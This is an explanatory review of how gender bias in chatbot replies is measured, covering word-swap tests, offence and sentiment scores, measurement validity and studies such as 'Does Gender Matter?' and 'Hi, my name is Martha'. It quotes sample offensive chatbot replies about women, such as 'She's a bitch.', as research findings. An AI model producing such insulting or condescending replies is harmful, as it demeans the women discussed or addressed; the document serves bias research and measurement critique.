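# Gender and the offensiveness and sentiment of chatbot replies: findings and measurement validity

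## What is being compared when a chatbot is said to answer women worse?

A chatbot, or dialogue system, is a program that replies to messages in ordinary language. Since the late 2010s, researchers have asked whether chatbots reply differently when a message involves a woman instead of a man, and especially whether the replies become more offensive or more negative. A common method is the word-swap test, in which the researcher changes only the gendered words in a message ("he" to "she", "dad" to "mom"), gives both versions to the same system and compares the replies. Several hundred thousand replies are too many for people to read, so a second program, called a scoring tool, usually rates them. The tool may be a word-list method, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or another language model instructed to judge the replies.

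*Does Gender Matter?* (Liu, Dacon and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a chatbot trained on Twitter conversations. The researchers sent it the message "Hahaha, he has a really cute laugh and smile", and its reply began "He really is the sweetest" and went on about his smile. When they changed "he" to "she", it replied "She cute but she is also kinda evil." The paper labels the first reply positive in sentiment and the second negative.

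This system picks the stored reply that best matches the message, without any randomness, and only one word of the message changed, so that word caused the difference between the two replies. But the pair was chosen as an illustration, and another message might bring the unkind reply to "he". Changing "laugh" to "giggle" might also have changed the reply just as much. If a system is that sensitive to small edits, it will produce striking pairs in both directions, and only an average over many pairs can distinguish that sensitivity from a bias against women.

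### The kinds of system

The system in the example was a retrieval model. It stores replies that people wrote, converts the incoming message into a list of numbers, and returns the stored reply whose numbers fit best. Liu and colleagues stocked it with 500,000 utterances chosen at random from their Twitter data. So a Twitter user wrote the words "kinda evil" in another conversation, and the model only selected them. When such a system answers badly, the fault could lie in the stored replies or in the matching. Liu and colleagues mention one remedy for retrieval models, which is to delete the biased replies from the stock.

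A generative model composes its reply word by word. *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems* (2019) explains that a retrieval model searches a collection of human replies, while a generative model searches every possible string of words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a ten-word reply can take 10,000^10, or 10^40, forms, so no one can review the possible replies in advance and remove the bad ones. The early generative models learned by imitating dialogue. The one that Liu and colleagues tested alongside their retrieval model was trained on about 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and replies, and nothing in that training rewarded courtesy. Whatever tone Twitter users took toward women was part of what the model learned to reproduce.

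Today's assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are also generative, but they are instruction-tuned, meaning that they are trained to follow instructions as well as to imitate text. A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. Developers then adjust it with curated examples of good conversations, human ratings of its output and sometimes AI feedback based on written principles. They also add content filters and a hidden set of instructions called the system prompt. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes these steps. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) credits OpenAI's InstructGPT with first showing that training on human feedback could turn a text predictor into a model that follows instructions.

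Developers train and filter newer chatbots against open insults, so a word-swap test that counts insults may find very few. Replies also vary by chance. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a developer obtaining a reply by sampling a continuation of a dialogue between a user and a character known as the Assistant. The same message can therefore draw a warm reply one time and a cool one the next. A single swapped pair doesn't isolate the effect of the word, so the tester has to send each version many times. Some older generative systems also sample their replies. Sheng, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing Persona Biases in Dialogue Systems*, ran the chatbot Blender without randomness, but their other chatbot, DialoGPT, drew each next word from the 40 likeliest.

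### Where the woman is

The phrase "answers women worse" doesn't specify the woman's role in the conversation. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between the gender of the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the speaker. Applying this distinction to a chatbot's reply gives three senses of a female-framed input, meaning any message to the system that marks someone as a woman.

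The woman may be the person the message is about, as in "My sister failed her driving test again. What should I tell her?" The user could be of any gender. The message about the cute laugh is another example.

The woman may be the user, as in "I'm a woman of 52 and I failed my driving test again. What now?" The cue to her gender can also come from outside the message, such as from a first name the assistant has on file.

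The chatbot itself may also be given the persona of a woman. The operator sets it up with a line such as "I am a woman", and a user of either sex then asks it about the driving test. Sheng, Arnold and colleagues did this by placing a one-sentence persona before each message.

An unpleasant reply does different damage in each case. A sneer at the sister is about somebody who is absent, whereas the 52-year-old reads hers herself. When the system plays a woman, the target may be any third party, and Sheng and colleagues worry that users may take the replies as a true picture of what women think. There is no reason to assume that a system that does badly in one of these situations does badly in the others. The situations can also overlap. Dinan and colleagues use the sentence "Hey, John, I'm Jane!", which is both addressed to a man and spoken as a woman.

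### What "worse" could mean

Suppose a user writes, "My sister starts as a site engineer on Monday." The four replies below are invented, with ratings that a reasonable reader might give.

| Reply | Offensive wording | Sentiment | Disrespects the sister | Stereotypes women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Holy shit, good for her!" | yes | positive | no | no |
| "Oh no. The hours are terrible and the winters are worse." | no | negative | no | no |
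| "How sweet of them to let her have a go." | no | positive | yes | no |
| "Great! Women are so good at keeping a team happy." | no | positive | arguable | yes |

Offensiveness is loosely defined. Sheng, Arnold and colleagues say it overlaps with abusive language, toxicity and hate speech, and a strict reader would also count friendly swearing as offensive. Studies usually report it as an offence rate, the share of replies that a classifier labels offensive.

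Sentiment is how positive or negative the wording is overall, whoever it concerns, and a sentiment score expresses this as a number. The warning about hours and winters is negative but civil. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced a separate measure, regard, for how a text makes a person or group look, which sentiment misses. Their example "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" is negative in sentiment but high in regard, while "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" is positive in sentiment but low in regard.

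Low regard is close to what this table calls disrespect, but some definitions require more. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) count a text as demeaning when it disempowers a social group, or a person because of membership in that group. "How sweet of them to let her have a go" is condescending but gives no reason, so a reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether it qualifies. A word-swap test can show whether the same system regularly congratulates brothers and patronises sisters, which would make her sex the likely reason.

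Corvi and colleagues define stereotyping as presenting the members of a group as like one another and unlike outsiders, and treating the trait in question as a mark of truly belonging. It can be negative, neutral or flattering. They mention benevolent sexism, which praises women for fitting a role, and the fourth reply is a mild case. Such a reply would raise a sentiment score without being counted as offensive.

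Readers will dispute some of these ratings because they disagree about what "offensive" and "disrespectful" should cover, and better software would not settle that disagreement.

### Scores and what stands behind them

Psychologists and social scientists have long measured properties that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social status, which they call constructs. A study of chatbots might have disrespect toward women as its construct and use an offence rate as a stand-in. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that much trouble in research on fair algorithms comes from treating the construct and its stand-in as the same thing.

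A measurement is reliable if it can be repeated with the same result, and valid if it is right. A tool that counted how often the word "she" appears would give the same count every time for the same reply, but it would be worthless as a measure of disrespect. Reliability is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, built up as evidence accumulates.

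Validity also belongs to the conclusion drawn from a test, not to the test itself. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about bias tests for language models, where evidence that a score supports one conclusion does not show that it supports another. The paper also urges caution in interpreting the size of a score. A child who gets two of three hard sums right is not twice as good at arithmetic as a child who gets one right. Similarly, twice the offence rate means twice as many replies labelled offensive, but not necessarily twice the disrespect.

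Error matters most when it differs by gender. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with the heights that people give on dating sites. Both sexes add a little, but men do it more often and add more. Averaging over thousands of profiles removes random slips and leaves this one untouched, so the difference in height between the sexes looks larger than it is. For chatbots, write the gap as the average score for female-framed inputs minus the average score for male-framed inputs. If each score is the true value plus some error, then

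measured gap = real gap + (average error, female-framed − average error, male-framed).

Suppose a chatbot's replies are offensive 10% of the time for both genders, and a classifier catches all of those replies. It also wrongly flags 3% of the harmless replies when the message mentions a woman and 1% when it mentions a man. The measured offence rates are then 12.7% and 10.9%, a gap of 1.8 percentage points, although the real gap is zero. More data would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. A tool has measurement invariance when it gives equally offensive texts equal scores whichever gender they mention. In this example, such a tool would show no gap.

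### From a gap to a claim

Liu and colleagues call a system fair to two groups on a given measurement when the expected score of its replies is the same for both. A system can therefore be fair on sentiment and unfair on offensiveness. Unfairness in this sense is only a difference between two averages, and concluding from it that a chatbot treats women worse takes several further steps.

1. The gap has to be more than luck. It should come back with fresh messages and, for a system that samples, with fresh replies to the old ones.

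2. Gender has to be what caused it. A swap can change more than gender: the word list that Liu and colleagues use pairs "mr." with "mrs.", and only the second says that the person is married. Other messages turn odd, as when "she is pregnant" becomes "he is pregnant".

3. The difference has to lie in the replies, and not in the way the scoring tool reacts to words like "she". This is the condition of measurement invariance.

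4. The score has to track the construct named in the claim. A reply to a message about a woman may earn the label "offensive" for an insult to a football team. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, recommend comparing any measure of demeaning text with measures of merely hostile or negative text, to see whether it picks up anything of its own.

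5. The test has to resemble the use that the claim is about. Messages from Twitter may say little about people who ask an assistant for help with a tax form, and Wallach and colleagues hold that researchers must check validity again whenever they take a tool to a new setting.

6. The difference has to count as worse treatment. Corvi and colleagues distinguish what a system does from the effect it has in the world, and a test that scores replies observes only the former. Whether the difference wrongs or harms anyone takes evidence about people and a judgement about fairness.

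Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers tend to go from a broad idea to a measuring tool without first defining the idea. *Does Gender Matter?* moves within one sentence from a count of replies flagged by a classifier to the conclusion that dialogue systems "talk to females more unfriendly than males". The opening example, however, is about a woman and does not show who is reading it.

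A weak step does not make the claim false, since the same errors can hide a real difference as easily as create one. For example, a chatbot could always respond to news of a sister's new job with "How sweet of them to let her have a go" and to news of a brother's with plain congratulations. Its offence rate would be zero for both, and its sentiment scores might hardly differ.

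## What did the first word-swap experiments find?

Haochen Liu and five colleagues posted *Does Gender Matter?* in October 2019 and published a revised version in December 2020 at COLING, a computational linguistics conference. They call it a pioneering study of fairness in dialogue systems. The two chatbots they tested are long out of date, but later researchers reused their word list, their measures and their way of counting offensive replies. They also ran a parallel test on race and tried two methods of reducing the gaps.

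### Fairness as equal averages

Liu and colleagues write their definition of fairness, equal expected scores for both groups, as a formula. C_A is a message with male words and C_B is its word-swapped female version. The dialogue system D turns a message into a reply, and a measurement M turns the reply into a number. The system is fair to men and women on that measurement when

E[M(D(C_A))] = E[M(D(C_B))],

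where E stands for the average over all messages of the kind under test. For offensiveness, M is 1 if a classifier labels the reply offensive and 0 if it doesn't, so each side of the equation is an offence rate.

The definition compares averages, so a system could count as fair even if it insulted the woman in half of the pairs and the man in the other half, or insulted both in every pair.

The 2019 version had a different rule. There Liu and colleagues called a system fair if the male average minus the female average fell below a threshold, to which they gave no value. Taken literally, that rule could never convict a system of being ruder about women. More offence for female-framed inputs makes the difference negative, and a negative number is below any positive threshold. The published version replaces the threshold with a significance test:

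Z = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / √(S_A²/n + S_B²/n)

x̄_A and x̄_B are the average scores for the male-framed and female-framed messages, S_A² and S_B² are the variances of those scores, and n is the number of pairs. The denominator is the standard error, which estimates how far the difference in averages would typically be from its true value because of chance in the choice of messages. If the true difference is zero, Z falls between −1.96 and 1.96 in about 95% of tests. Liu and colleagues call a system unfair on a measurement when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a Z at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true averages were equal.

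### The message pairs

The word list has about 125 pairs, mainly pronouns, family words, occupations and titles. The researchers searched a Twitter collection of about 2.4 million exchanges for messages with at least one listed word, then swapped the listed words for their partners. They made 300,000 message pairs for each chatbot. Both chatbots had learned from a different Twitter collection, so the test messages resembled their training data but did not come from it.

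As with "mr." and "mrs.", some swaps change more than gender. "Bachelor" becomes "spinster", "masters" becomes "mistresses" and "wizard" becomes "witch", and the female word can be insulting or sexual in a way the male word is not. The chatbot may then reply more harshly to the female version because the message itself is harsher. Other listed words often refer to nobody in particular. "God" is on the list, so "oh my god, this traffic" would count as a male message and be paired with "oh my goddess, this traffic". "Man, I'm tired" would become "Woman, I'm tired", which sounds like a rude way to address someone.

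Swapping pronouns also produces errors. The list pairs "his" with "her" but has no entry for "him". A message such as "he said I should call him" would become "she said I should call him", which seems to involve two people. In the other direction, "her" always becomes "his", even where "him" would be correct. *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by largely the same team that reused the word list, includes an example of this. The female version of one message is about a sick girl and ends "get with her", while the male version is about a sick boy and ends with the ungrammatical "get with his".

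How much these faults matter depends on how often each word occurs, which Liu and colleagues don't report. Ordinary uses of "he" and "she" may well be far more common than "spinster". "God" and "man" as exclamations are harder to dismiss, because people often write that way on Twitter. The faults don't necessarily favour one sex, since a garbled message might draw a bland reply or a strange one. They do, however, make the average gap a measure of the effect of this list of substitutions, which is close to the effect of gender but not the same.

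### The two chatbots

The generative chatbot was a sequence-to-sequence (Seq2Seq) model. In such a model, an encoder reads the message word by word and compresses it into lists of numbers, and a decoder starts from those numbers and produces the reply one word at a time. This chatbot's encoder and decoder each had three layers of a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from each word to the next.

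The retrieval chatbot used a small, two-layer Transformer, the type of network that underlies current language models. During training, it learned to pick each message's real reply over the other replies in the same batch. Both chatbots received one message at a time, with no earlier conversation.

### The results for men and women

Liu and colleagues used a classifier built for dialogue to label each reply offensive or not. For sentiment they used VADER, a word-list tool with a scale from −1 to 1. Because VADER can be inaccurate on very short texts, they counted a reply as positive only above 0.8 and as negative only below −0.8, so their sentiment figures cover only strongly worded replies. To look for stereotypes, they counted words about careers ("engineer", "office") and families ("wedding", "parent"). They measured diversity by dividing the number of different words, and of different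 two-word sequences, by the total number of words and averaging the results.

| Measure | Generative, male-framed | Generative, female-framed | Retrieval, male-framed | Retrieval, female-framed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence rate | 36.763% | 40.098% | 21.081% | 23.758% |
| Strongly positive replies | 2.616% | 2.526% | 11.679% | 10.882% |
| Strongly negative replies | 0.714% | 1.149% | 1.859% | 1.961% |
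| Diversity | 0.193% | 0.190% | 3.183% | 2.424% |
| Career words per reply | 0.0034 | 0.0030 | 0.0095 | 0.0084 |
| Family words per reply | 0.0216 | 0.0351 | 0.1378 | 0.1466 |

Female-framed messages drew more offensive replies from both chatbots, along with more strongly negative replies, fewer strongly positive ones, less varied wording, fewer career words and more family words. Nine of the ten comparisons have a p-value below 0.05, not counting diversity of wording, which has no significance test. A common precaution with ten comparisons is to lower the threshold to 0.005. The generative model's gap in positive replies (p = 0.028) would then no longer be significant, and the retrieval model's gap in negative replies (p = 0.004) would only just remain so. The p-values for both offence gaps are far below either threshold.

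The exception among the ten is the generative model's career words, with Z = 1.25 and p = 0.21. The rates amount to about 1,020 career words in 300,000 replies to male-framed messages and 900 in the replies to female-framed ones. If each word had appeared in a separate reply, that difference would have given a significant Z of about 2.7. The published Z is lower because the counts varied much more from reply to reply. A likely reason is that the model sometimes got stuck repeating a word, so a few replies supplied many of the 1,920 career words. The test therefore gives no good evidence that this model's use of career words depended on gender. The retrieval model, whose replies were written by people, does show a career gap (p < 0.0001). The career and family word lists and counts changed between the 2019 and 2020 versions of the paper, but the offence and sentiment figures stayed the same.

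Diversity has no Z because the formula needs a score for each reply, and diversity is a property of a whole set of replies. For the same reason, it doesn't fit the fairness definition, in which M rates one reply at a time. The retrieval model's drop from 3.18% to 2.42% is still large. Its store may have held fewer replies containing "she" and "her", so it reused the same ones more often. Longer replies to female-framed messages would also lower the score, since the total number of words is in the denominator.

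### Recomputing the offence gap

Readers can check the Z for the generative model's offence rates from the published percentages. When every score is 0 or 1 and a share p of them are 1, the variance is p(1 − p).

1. For male-framed messages the variance is 0.36763 × 0.63237 = 0.23248.
2. For female-framed messages it is 0.40098 × 0.59902 = 0.24020.
3. The two add up to 0.47267 before rounding, and dividing by 300,000 gives 0.0000015756.
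4. The square root of that is 0.0012552, so the standard error is about an eighth of a percentage point.
5. The difference in rates is 0.36763 − 0.40098 = −0.03335, and −0.03335 / 0.0012552 = −26.57.

Liu and colleagues report a Z of −26.569, which is negative because they subtract the female rate from the male one. Chance in the choice of messages can't plausibly explain a value that large. But much of its size comes from the number of pairs, because Z grows with the square root of that number. With the same two rates and only 1,000 pairs, Z would have been about −1.5 and the chatbot would have passed as fair.

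The formula treats the two sets of replies as unrelated samples, although they come from matched messages. If the two versions of a message tend to get similar replies, as one would expect, the true standard error is smaller, so the correct Z would be higher than 26.6 and the evidence stronger.

The classifier flagged 110,289 replies to male-framed messages as offensive and 120,294 replies to female-framed ones, a difference of 10,005. Two very different chatbots could produce these same averages. Perhaps only the female version drew an offensive reply in 10,005 pairs, and in no pair did only the male version draw one. That chatbot would be consistently worse about women. Or perhaps only the female version drew an offensive reply in 50,005 pairs, and only the male version did in 40,000. That chatbot would be erratic, with a modest lean against women. The paired messages could have shown which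 pattern occurred, but Liu and colleagues did not publish the necessary counts.

### The gaps per thousand replies

The published tables express each difference as a percentage of the male figure. The generative model's gap is 9.1% for offensive replies and 60.9% for strongly negative ones. Strongly negative replies were rare, so a small number of extra ones produces a large percentage increase. Counting extra replies, or extra words, per thousand replies makes the measures easier to compare. A plus sign means more for female-framed messages.

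| Per 1,000 replies | Generative | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | +33.4 | +26.8 |
| Strongly positive | −0.9 | −8.0 |
| Strongly negative | +4.4 | +1.0 |
| Career words | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Family words | +13.5 | +8.8 |

The classifier labeled about 368 of every 1,000 generative chatbot replies to male-framed messages as offensive, compared with about 401 of every 1,000 replies to the female versions of the same messages. That is one extra offensive reply for every 30 messages. For the retrieval chatbot, it is one extra for every 37. The female versions also drew one extra strongly negative reply for every 230 messages from the generative chatbot and one for every 980 from the retrieval chatbot.

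The offence gap is repeatable with new messages and large enough that a heavy user could encounter it, but it is small compared with the overall rate of offensive replies. That rate differed much more between chatbots than between pronouns. For male-framed messages, the generative model's rate was 157 per thousand higher than the retrieval model's, though the two models did not necessarily receive the same messages.

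An offence rate above a third is startling for small talk, and the diversity figures suggest one reason to be careful with it. If the generative model's replies averaged ten words, its 300,000 replies to male-framed messages would total three million words. A diversity of 0.193% would then mean that the number of different words, averaged with the number of different two-word sequences, was under 6,000. The model must have kept repeating a limited stock of phrases. If the classifier misjudged one common phrase, and the model used that phrase more often in reply to messages with "she", the same mistake would be repeated thousands of times in the count for female-framed messages.

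### Who the replies were about

Liu and colleagues conclude from these results that "females receive more offensive responses from both models". Like the claim that systems are "more unfriendly" to females, this describes a woman reading the reply, but the experiment mostly varied the person mentioned in the message.

Some listed words can indicate the gender of the writer, as in "I'm a father of two", or of the person addressed, as in "thank you, sir". Others are ambiguous, since changing "my boyfriend" to "my girlfriend" alters the partner's gender and perhaps also a reader's guess about who is writing. Liu and colleagues did not sort the messages by role, so their average mixes an unknown number of such cases with the rest.

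The follow-up, which shares four of its six authors with the first study, is more exact on this point. Liu, Wang and colleagues adopt Dinan and colleagues' distinction and say they want to reduce bias in replies about a person. In one example that fits this description well, their chatbot insults the woman being discussed, regardless of who is typing. It replied "He's a real one" to the message "He ain't cooking, that's the problem!" and "She's a bitch." to the version with "she".

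The design therefore supports a narrower finding than the published sentence. When a Twitter-style message mentioned a woman instead of a man, a classifier labelled these two chatbots' replies offensive about three percentage points more often. The experiment did not compare women and men who used the chatbots, so it does not show whether women fared worse.

### Other limits of the design

Liu and colleagues did not have people rate the replies. They criticise earlier work for relying on human evaluation, which they consider highly subjective and hard to scale. That objection is fair for scoring all 1.2 million replies (two chatbots, two versions of each of 300,000 messages), but weaker for reading a few hundred flagged ones. A sample of that size would have shown what share of the flagged replies insulted the person mentioned, what share insulted the user and what share merely contained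 swearing.

The word pairs are binary, which leaves out people who are neither men nor women. The messages also have no neutral version, such as one about "they" or "my friend", to serve as a baseline. Without one, the researchers could not tell whether a gap between the male and female versions meant the chatbots were harsher about women or gentler about men than about a person of unstated gender.

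Two trained models are also weak evidence about dialogue systems in general. They produce replies in different ways, so the fact that both lean the same way is some evidence of a wider pattern. But both were trained on the same Twitter conversations, which could entirely explain the agreement. The test also used single messages, so it could not show whether an unkind reply about a woman was a one-off or set the tone for the rest of a conversation.

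### Later tests

Liu, Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement on two new generative models before trying to remove the bias. One was trained on Twitter data and the other on data from a Reddit forum about films. They tested each model on 30,000 message pairs from its own source. The Twitter model's offence rate was 17.5% for male-framed messages and 22.3% for female-framed ones. The Reddit model's rates were 21.3% and 27.3%. The gaps of 4.8 and 6.0 percentage points are in the same direction as in the first study, but larger.

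The direction of the gap stayed the same when the models and messages changed, but the rates and the size of the gap did not. By its description, the new Twitter model closely resembles the earlier generative one, with the same type of network, the same number of layers and a training set of the same size from the same public source. Yet its offence rate for male-framed messages was less than half of the earlier 36.8%. The rate of strongly positive replies rose from 2.6% in the first study to 12.2% for male-framed messages and from 2.5% to 4.6% for female-framed ones, which widened the gap from about one reply per thousand to 75.

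The new test messages may account for some of this, as may random variation from training a model again from scratch. The first study's standard error covers neither. It gives a 95% confidence interval of about 31 to 36 extra offensive replies per thousand for the generative model, whereas the follow-up found 48. The interval applies to one trained model and one kind of message, so another model of the same design can fall well outside it.

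Some of the follow-up's largest percentage differences rest on very few replies. By the authors' figures, the Reddit model gave strongly negative replies 283% more often after female-framed messages, or about 54 times out of 30,000 compared with 14. The difference is too large to be luck, but it is only about 40 replies.

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the original experiment, but several groups did related work. *Queens are Powerful too* (2019) also used a classifier to count offensive replies, this time from chatbots trained on LIGHT, a set of role-played fantasy dialogues. It compared chatbots with one another rather than messages about men with messages about women. The classifier flagged 10.4% of the bias-reduced model's utterances, at least 13% of the unmodified model's, and at least 13% of the lines people had written for the same dialogues. The result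 for human-written lines suggests that such a classifier can apply the "offensive" label quite freely.

Eaton and Naghavi formally reproduced that paper in *Reproduction and Extension of "Queens are Powerful too"*. They aimed to confirm that the original paper's training methods bring the share of gendered words in a chatbot's output close to the share in human dialogue. None of the main claims they set out to check was about offensive replies.

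Sheng and colleagues come closer to an independent test of offensiveness, but they changed the persona the chatbot played, not the person under discussion. They found that Blender's rate of inoffensive replies varied more across personas than DialoGPT's, and that DialoGPT's rate was generally higher. A chatbot's offensiveness can therefore depend on an identity mentioned in its input, which broadly agrees with Liu and colleagues' results but doesn't confirm the gap they found between messages about men and messages about women.

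By 2021 the overall level of offence had also changed. In *Hi, my name is Martha* (2021), researchers had versions of BlenderBot talk to themselves and ran a different offensiveness classifier on the conversations. The classifier flagged much less than 1% of utterances for every version. Self-chats are tamer than Twitter messages, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 21% to 40% in the first study. But a gap of three percentage points between men and women is impossible when less than 1% of replies are offensive.

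## Does it matter whether the woman is the topic or the user?

The gap Liu and colleagues found was mostly between messages about women and messages about men. It need not produce an equal gap, or any gap, between the women and men who use a chatbot.

A made-up case shows how the two gaps are connected. Suppose a chatbot replies offensively to 23% of messages about a woman and 20% of messages about a man, and its replies do not depend on who is typing. Suppose also that 60% of women's messages are about a woman, compared with 40% of men's, and that the rest are about a man. Women then get offensive replies to 0.6 × 23% + 0.4 × 20% = 21.8% of their messages, and men to 21.2% of theirs. The three-point gap between topics has become a gap of 0.6 points between users. For any chatbot whose replies ignore the user,

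gap between users = gap between topics × (share of women's messages about women − share of men's messages about women).

A chatbot that is ruder only when the topic is a woman will show no gap between male and female users if both groups write about women equally often. A chatbot could also be polite about everyone it discusses but talk down to users called Emma. Swapping "he" for "she" in messages about third parties would not reveal this.

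### Speaking about, to and as

Dinan and colleagues distinguish between the gender of the person discussed, the addressee and the speaker. They trained classifiers to predict each one because they wanted to know whether a text reflects gender differently depending on the person's role.

Their training data came from eight existing collections, including Wikipedia biographies, film subtitles, restaurant reviews and several sets of chit-chat. Few of these recorded everyone's gender, so the researchers often inferred it. In the biographies they counted pronouns. In the subtitles they looked for words such as "daughter", consulted US baby-name statistics, and assumed the next character to speak was the addressee. When a speaker's or addressee's gender was unknown, they assigned one at random and switched it between passes through the data, which taught the model to split such lines about evenly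 between the genders.

The classifier converts a text and each possible label, such as "to: feminine", into lists of numbers and picks the label that fits best, much as a retrieval chatbot picks a reply.

Because the inferred labels were noisy, the researchers built a separate test set. Paid writers took on personas and discussed a Wikipedia biography. A second group of writers then rewrote each line to make the gender clear in one role. For example, a writer could make "I just got off work" a line about a woman by adding a coffee with "my friend and her dog". This produced about 780 lines per role. The table gives the average of each classifier's accuracy on the lines marked as masculine and its accuracy on those marked as feminine, so a classifier that always answered "masculine" would score 50%.

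| Role in training | Person discussed | Addressee | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person discussed only | 70.4% | 44.4% | 67.8% |
| Addressee only | 50.1% | 49.4% | 50.4% |
| Speaker only | 47.0% | 57.3% | 78.2% |
| All three | 62.6% | 78.3% | 72.2% |

Dinan and colleagues conclude that gender is expressed differently in speakers, addressees and people discussed, because a classifier trained on one of these roles cannot handle the others. The figures support this only in part. The classifier trained on people discussed did nearly as well on speakers as on its own role. The one trained on addressees labelled almost every line masculine and failed even on addressees, so its failure on the other two roles is not evidence that the roles differ. The better evidence comes from the classifier trained on speakers, which was right 78% of the time about speakers and 47% about people discussed.

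The test lines were also easier to classify than ordinary talk because the writers had made the gender explicit. On lines from film subtitles, fantasy role-play and persona-based chats, the classifier trained on all three roles identified the addressee's gender only 54% to 60% of the time, though on these lines it could also wrongly answer "neutral".

In a further experiment, the researchers used the classifier to tag 250,000 Reddit comments, trained a chatbot for each role on the tagged comments, and had it write 1,000 replies under each tag. Replies tagged as being about a woman contained 1,151 words from a list of gendered words, 80% of them feminine. Replies tagged as addressed to a woman contained only 246, about half of them feminine. People seldom use words like "she" or "mother" for the person they are talking to, so a word-swap test that changes such words will mostly change who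 is being discussed. A researcher who wants to vary the user's gender needs another cue, such as a name or a self-description.

### Offensive lines about women and to women

Dinan and colleagues also ran the classifier trained on all three roles on a dataset of lines already labelled safe or offensive. Among the lines that it marked as either masculine or feminine, these shares were feminine:

| Role | Safe lines | Offensive lines |
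|---|---|---|
| Person discussed | 19.0% | 29.3% |
| Addressee | 55.3% | 39.9% |
| Speaker | 57.7% | 34.9% |

Women were a larger share of the people discussed in offensive lines than in safe ones, but a smaller share of the people addressed. The odds that a line was offensive were about 1.8 times as high when it was about a woman as when it was about a man [(29.3/70.7) / (19.0/81.0)]. They were about half as high when the line was addressed to a woman as when it was addressed to a man.

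The classifier predicted the genders in this table, which weakens the result. If it had learned from films that men swear at men, it would tend to label a line full of swearing as addressed to a man. The reversal could then partly reflect the classifier's bias rather than the addressees' actual genders. The dataset also did not consist of chatbot replies to users of known gender.

The researchers also listed the 20 most frequent words in lines that the classifier confidently marked as being about women, and did the same for men, leaving out very common and very short words. They judged 75% of the words from lines about women to be gendered, sexual or swear words, compared with 25% of the words from lines about men. Ordinary gendered nouns count toward both percentages, so these figures do not measure insults alone.

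### Chatbots that meet a woman's name

In *Hi, my name is Martha*, the woman is a participant in the conversation. Two copies of a chatbot talked to each other for 12 turns, and the first copy always opened with "Hi! My name is ..." and a first name from a list of 383, each associated with women or men. Both copies also received a randomly chosen persona, such as a fondness for hiking, to vary the conversations. The researchers generated about 920,000 conversations per model, or roughly 2,400 per name.

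A chatbot playing a woman or a man produces Speaker A's later lines, and Speaker B addresses that character. The design therefore covers both speech by a female or male character and speech to one, though no human user takes part.

To measure the effect of the name, the researchers applied Dinan and colleagues' classifier to every line after the introduction. It predicted the speaker's gender from Speaker A's lines and the addressee's gender from Speaker B's. If the name had no influence, the predictions would match the name's gender half the time. For BlenderBot3B, the largest model tested, they matched 51.4% of the time. The rate was 51.2% for Speaker A's lines and 51.5% for Speaker B's, so the name affected how the chatbot addressed the character at least as much as how it played the character.

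Several other results suggest that gender, and not just the variety of names, causes this small effect. The classifier beat chance by 1.5 points for names given to one sex more than 99% of the time, but by only 0.15 points for names given to one sex less than 75% of the time. It beat chance by 2.9 points when Speaker A opened with a description such as "I am an elderly woman" instead of a name. The effect was strongest near the start of the conversation and then faded.

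The paper also reports that larger models show more bias. The largest model scored highest, but the 400-million-parameter version scored 0.2 points, lower than the 90-million-parameter version, which scored 0.6.

A figure of 1.4 points is hard to interpret because it depends on the classifier as well as the chatbot. A classifier that often misses an addressee's gender in human dialogue will also miss differences between these conversations. Word counts are more concrete. Unusually common words after a woman's name included "mom", "mall", "fashion", "waitress" and "broccoli", while those after a man's name included "finance", "poker", "engineering" and "unemployed". Mentions of occupations tended to follow the actual shares of women and men in those jobs in the United States (correlation 0.58). These are differences in subject matter, and most are neither friendly nor unfriendly.

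A separate classifier flagged 0.23% of BlenderBot3B's utterances as offensive, but the paper doesn't split this rate by the gender of the name, so whether offensiveness differs by gender remains open. If half the conversations opened with a woman's name, the gap could be at most 0.46 percentage points, and only if every offensive utterance came from conversations that opened with names of the same gender. Liu and colleagues found that their generative chatbot's offence rate was about 9% higher for female-framed messages. A proportional gap here would be about 0.02 points, or one extra offensive utterance in every 5,000.

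With about ten million utterances per model, the researchers had enough data to look for a gap of that size. They would still have had to check individual names, because a quirk in the replies to one of the 383 names could create a gender gap that had little to do with gender. BlenderBot3B often answered "Hi! My name is Martha." by demanding in capital letters to know why the speaker had said that name, which the paper describes as an apparent quirk of training. Over 90% of the replies containing the phrase "real name" were responses to the name Prince, because the model connected it with the musician.

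### Unwanted sympathy

Offence rates also miss misplaced pity. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *I'm sorry to hear that*, describe a user who told the chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 that she was a woman who is hard of hearing. The chatbot replied that it was sorry to hear that and was sure she could still enjoy hiking. An autistic father also got an "I'm sorry to hear that." Both replies are kindly worded but treat a fact about the user as a misfortune.

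The researchers built the HolisticBias dataset to find such patterns. It has 594 descriptors, such as "Deaf", "Catholic" or "transgender", grouped into 13 categories. They inserted each descriptor, with a noun such as "grandmother" or "guy", into 26 sentence templates, producing about 460,000 sentences. Many templates describe the user, as in "Hi! I am a Catholic grandmother." Others ask what the chatbot thinks of a group or say that the user loves or hates its members, so the results mix replies to users who belong to a group with replies about the group.

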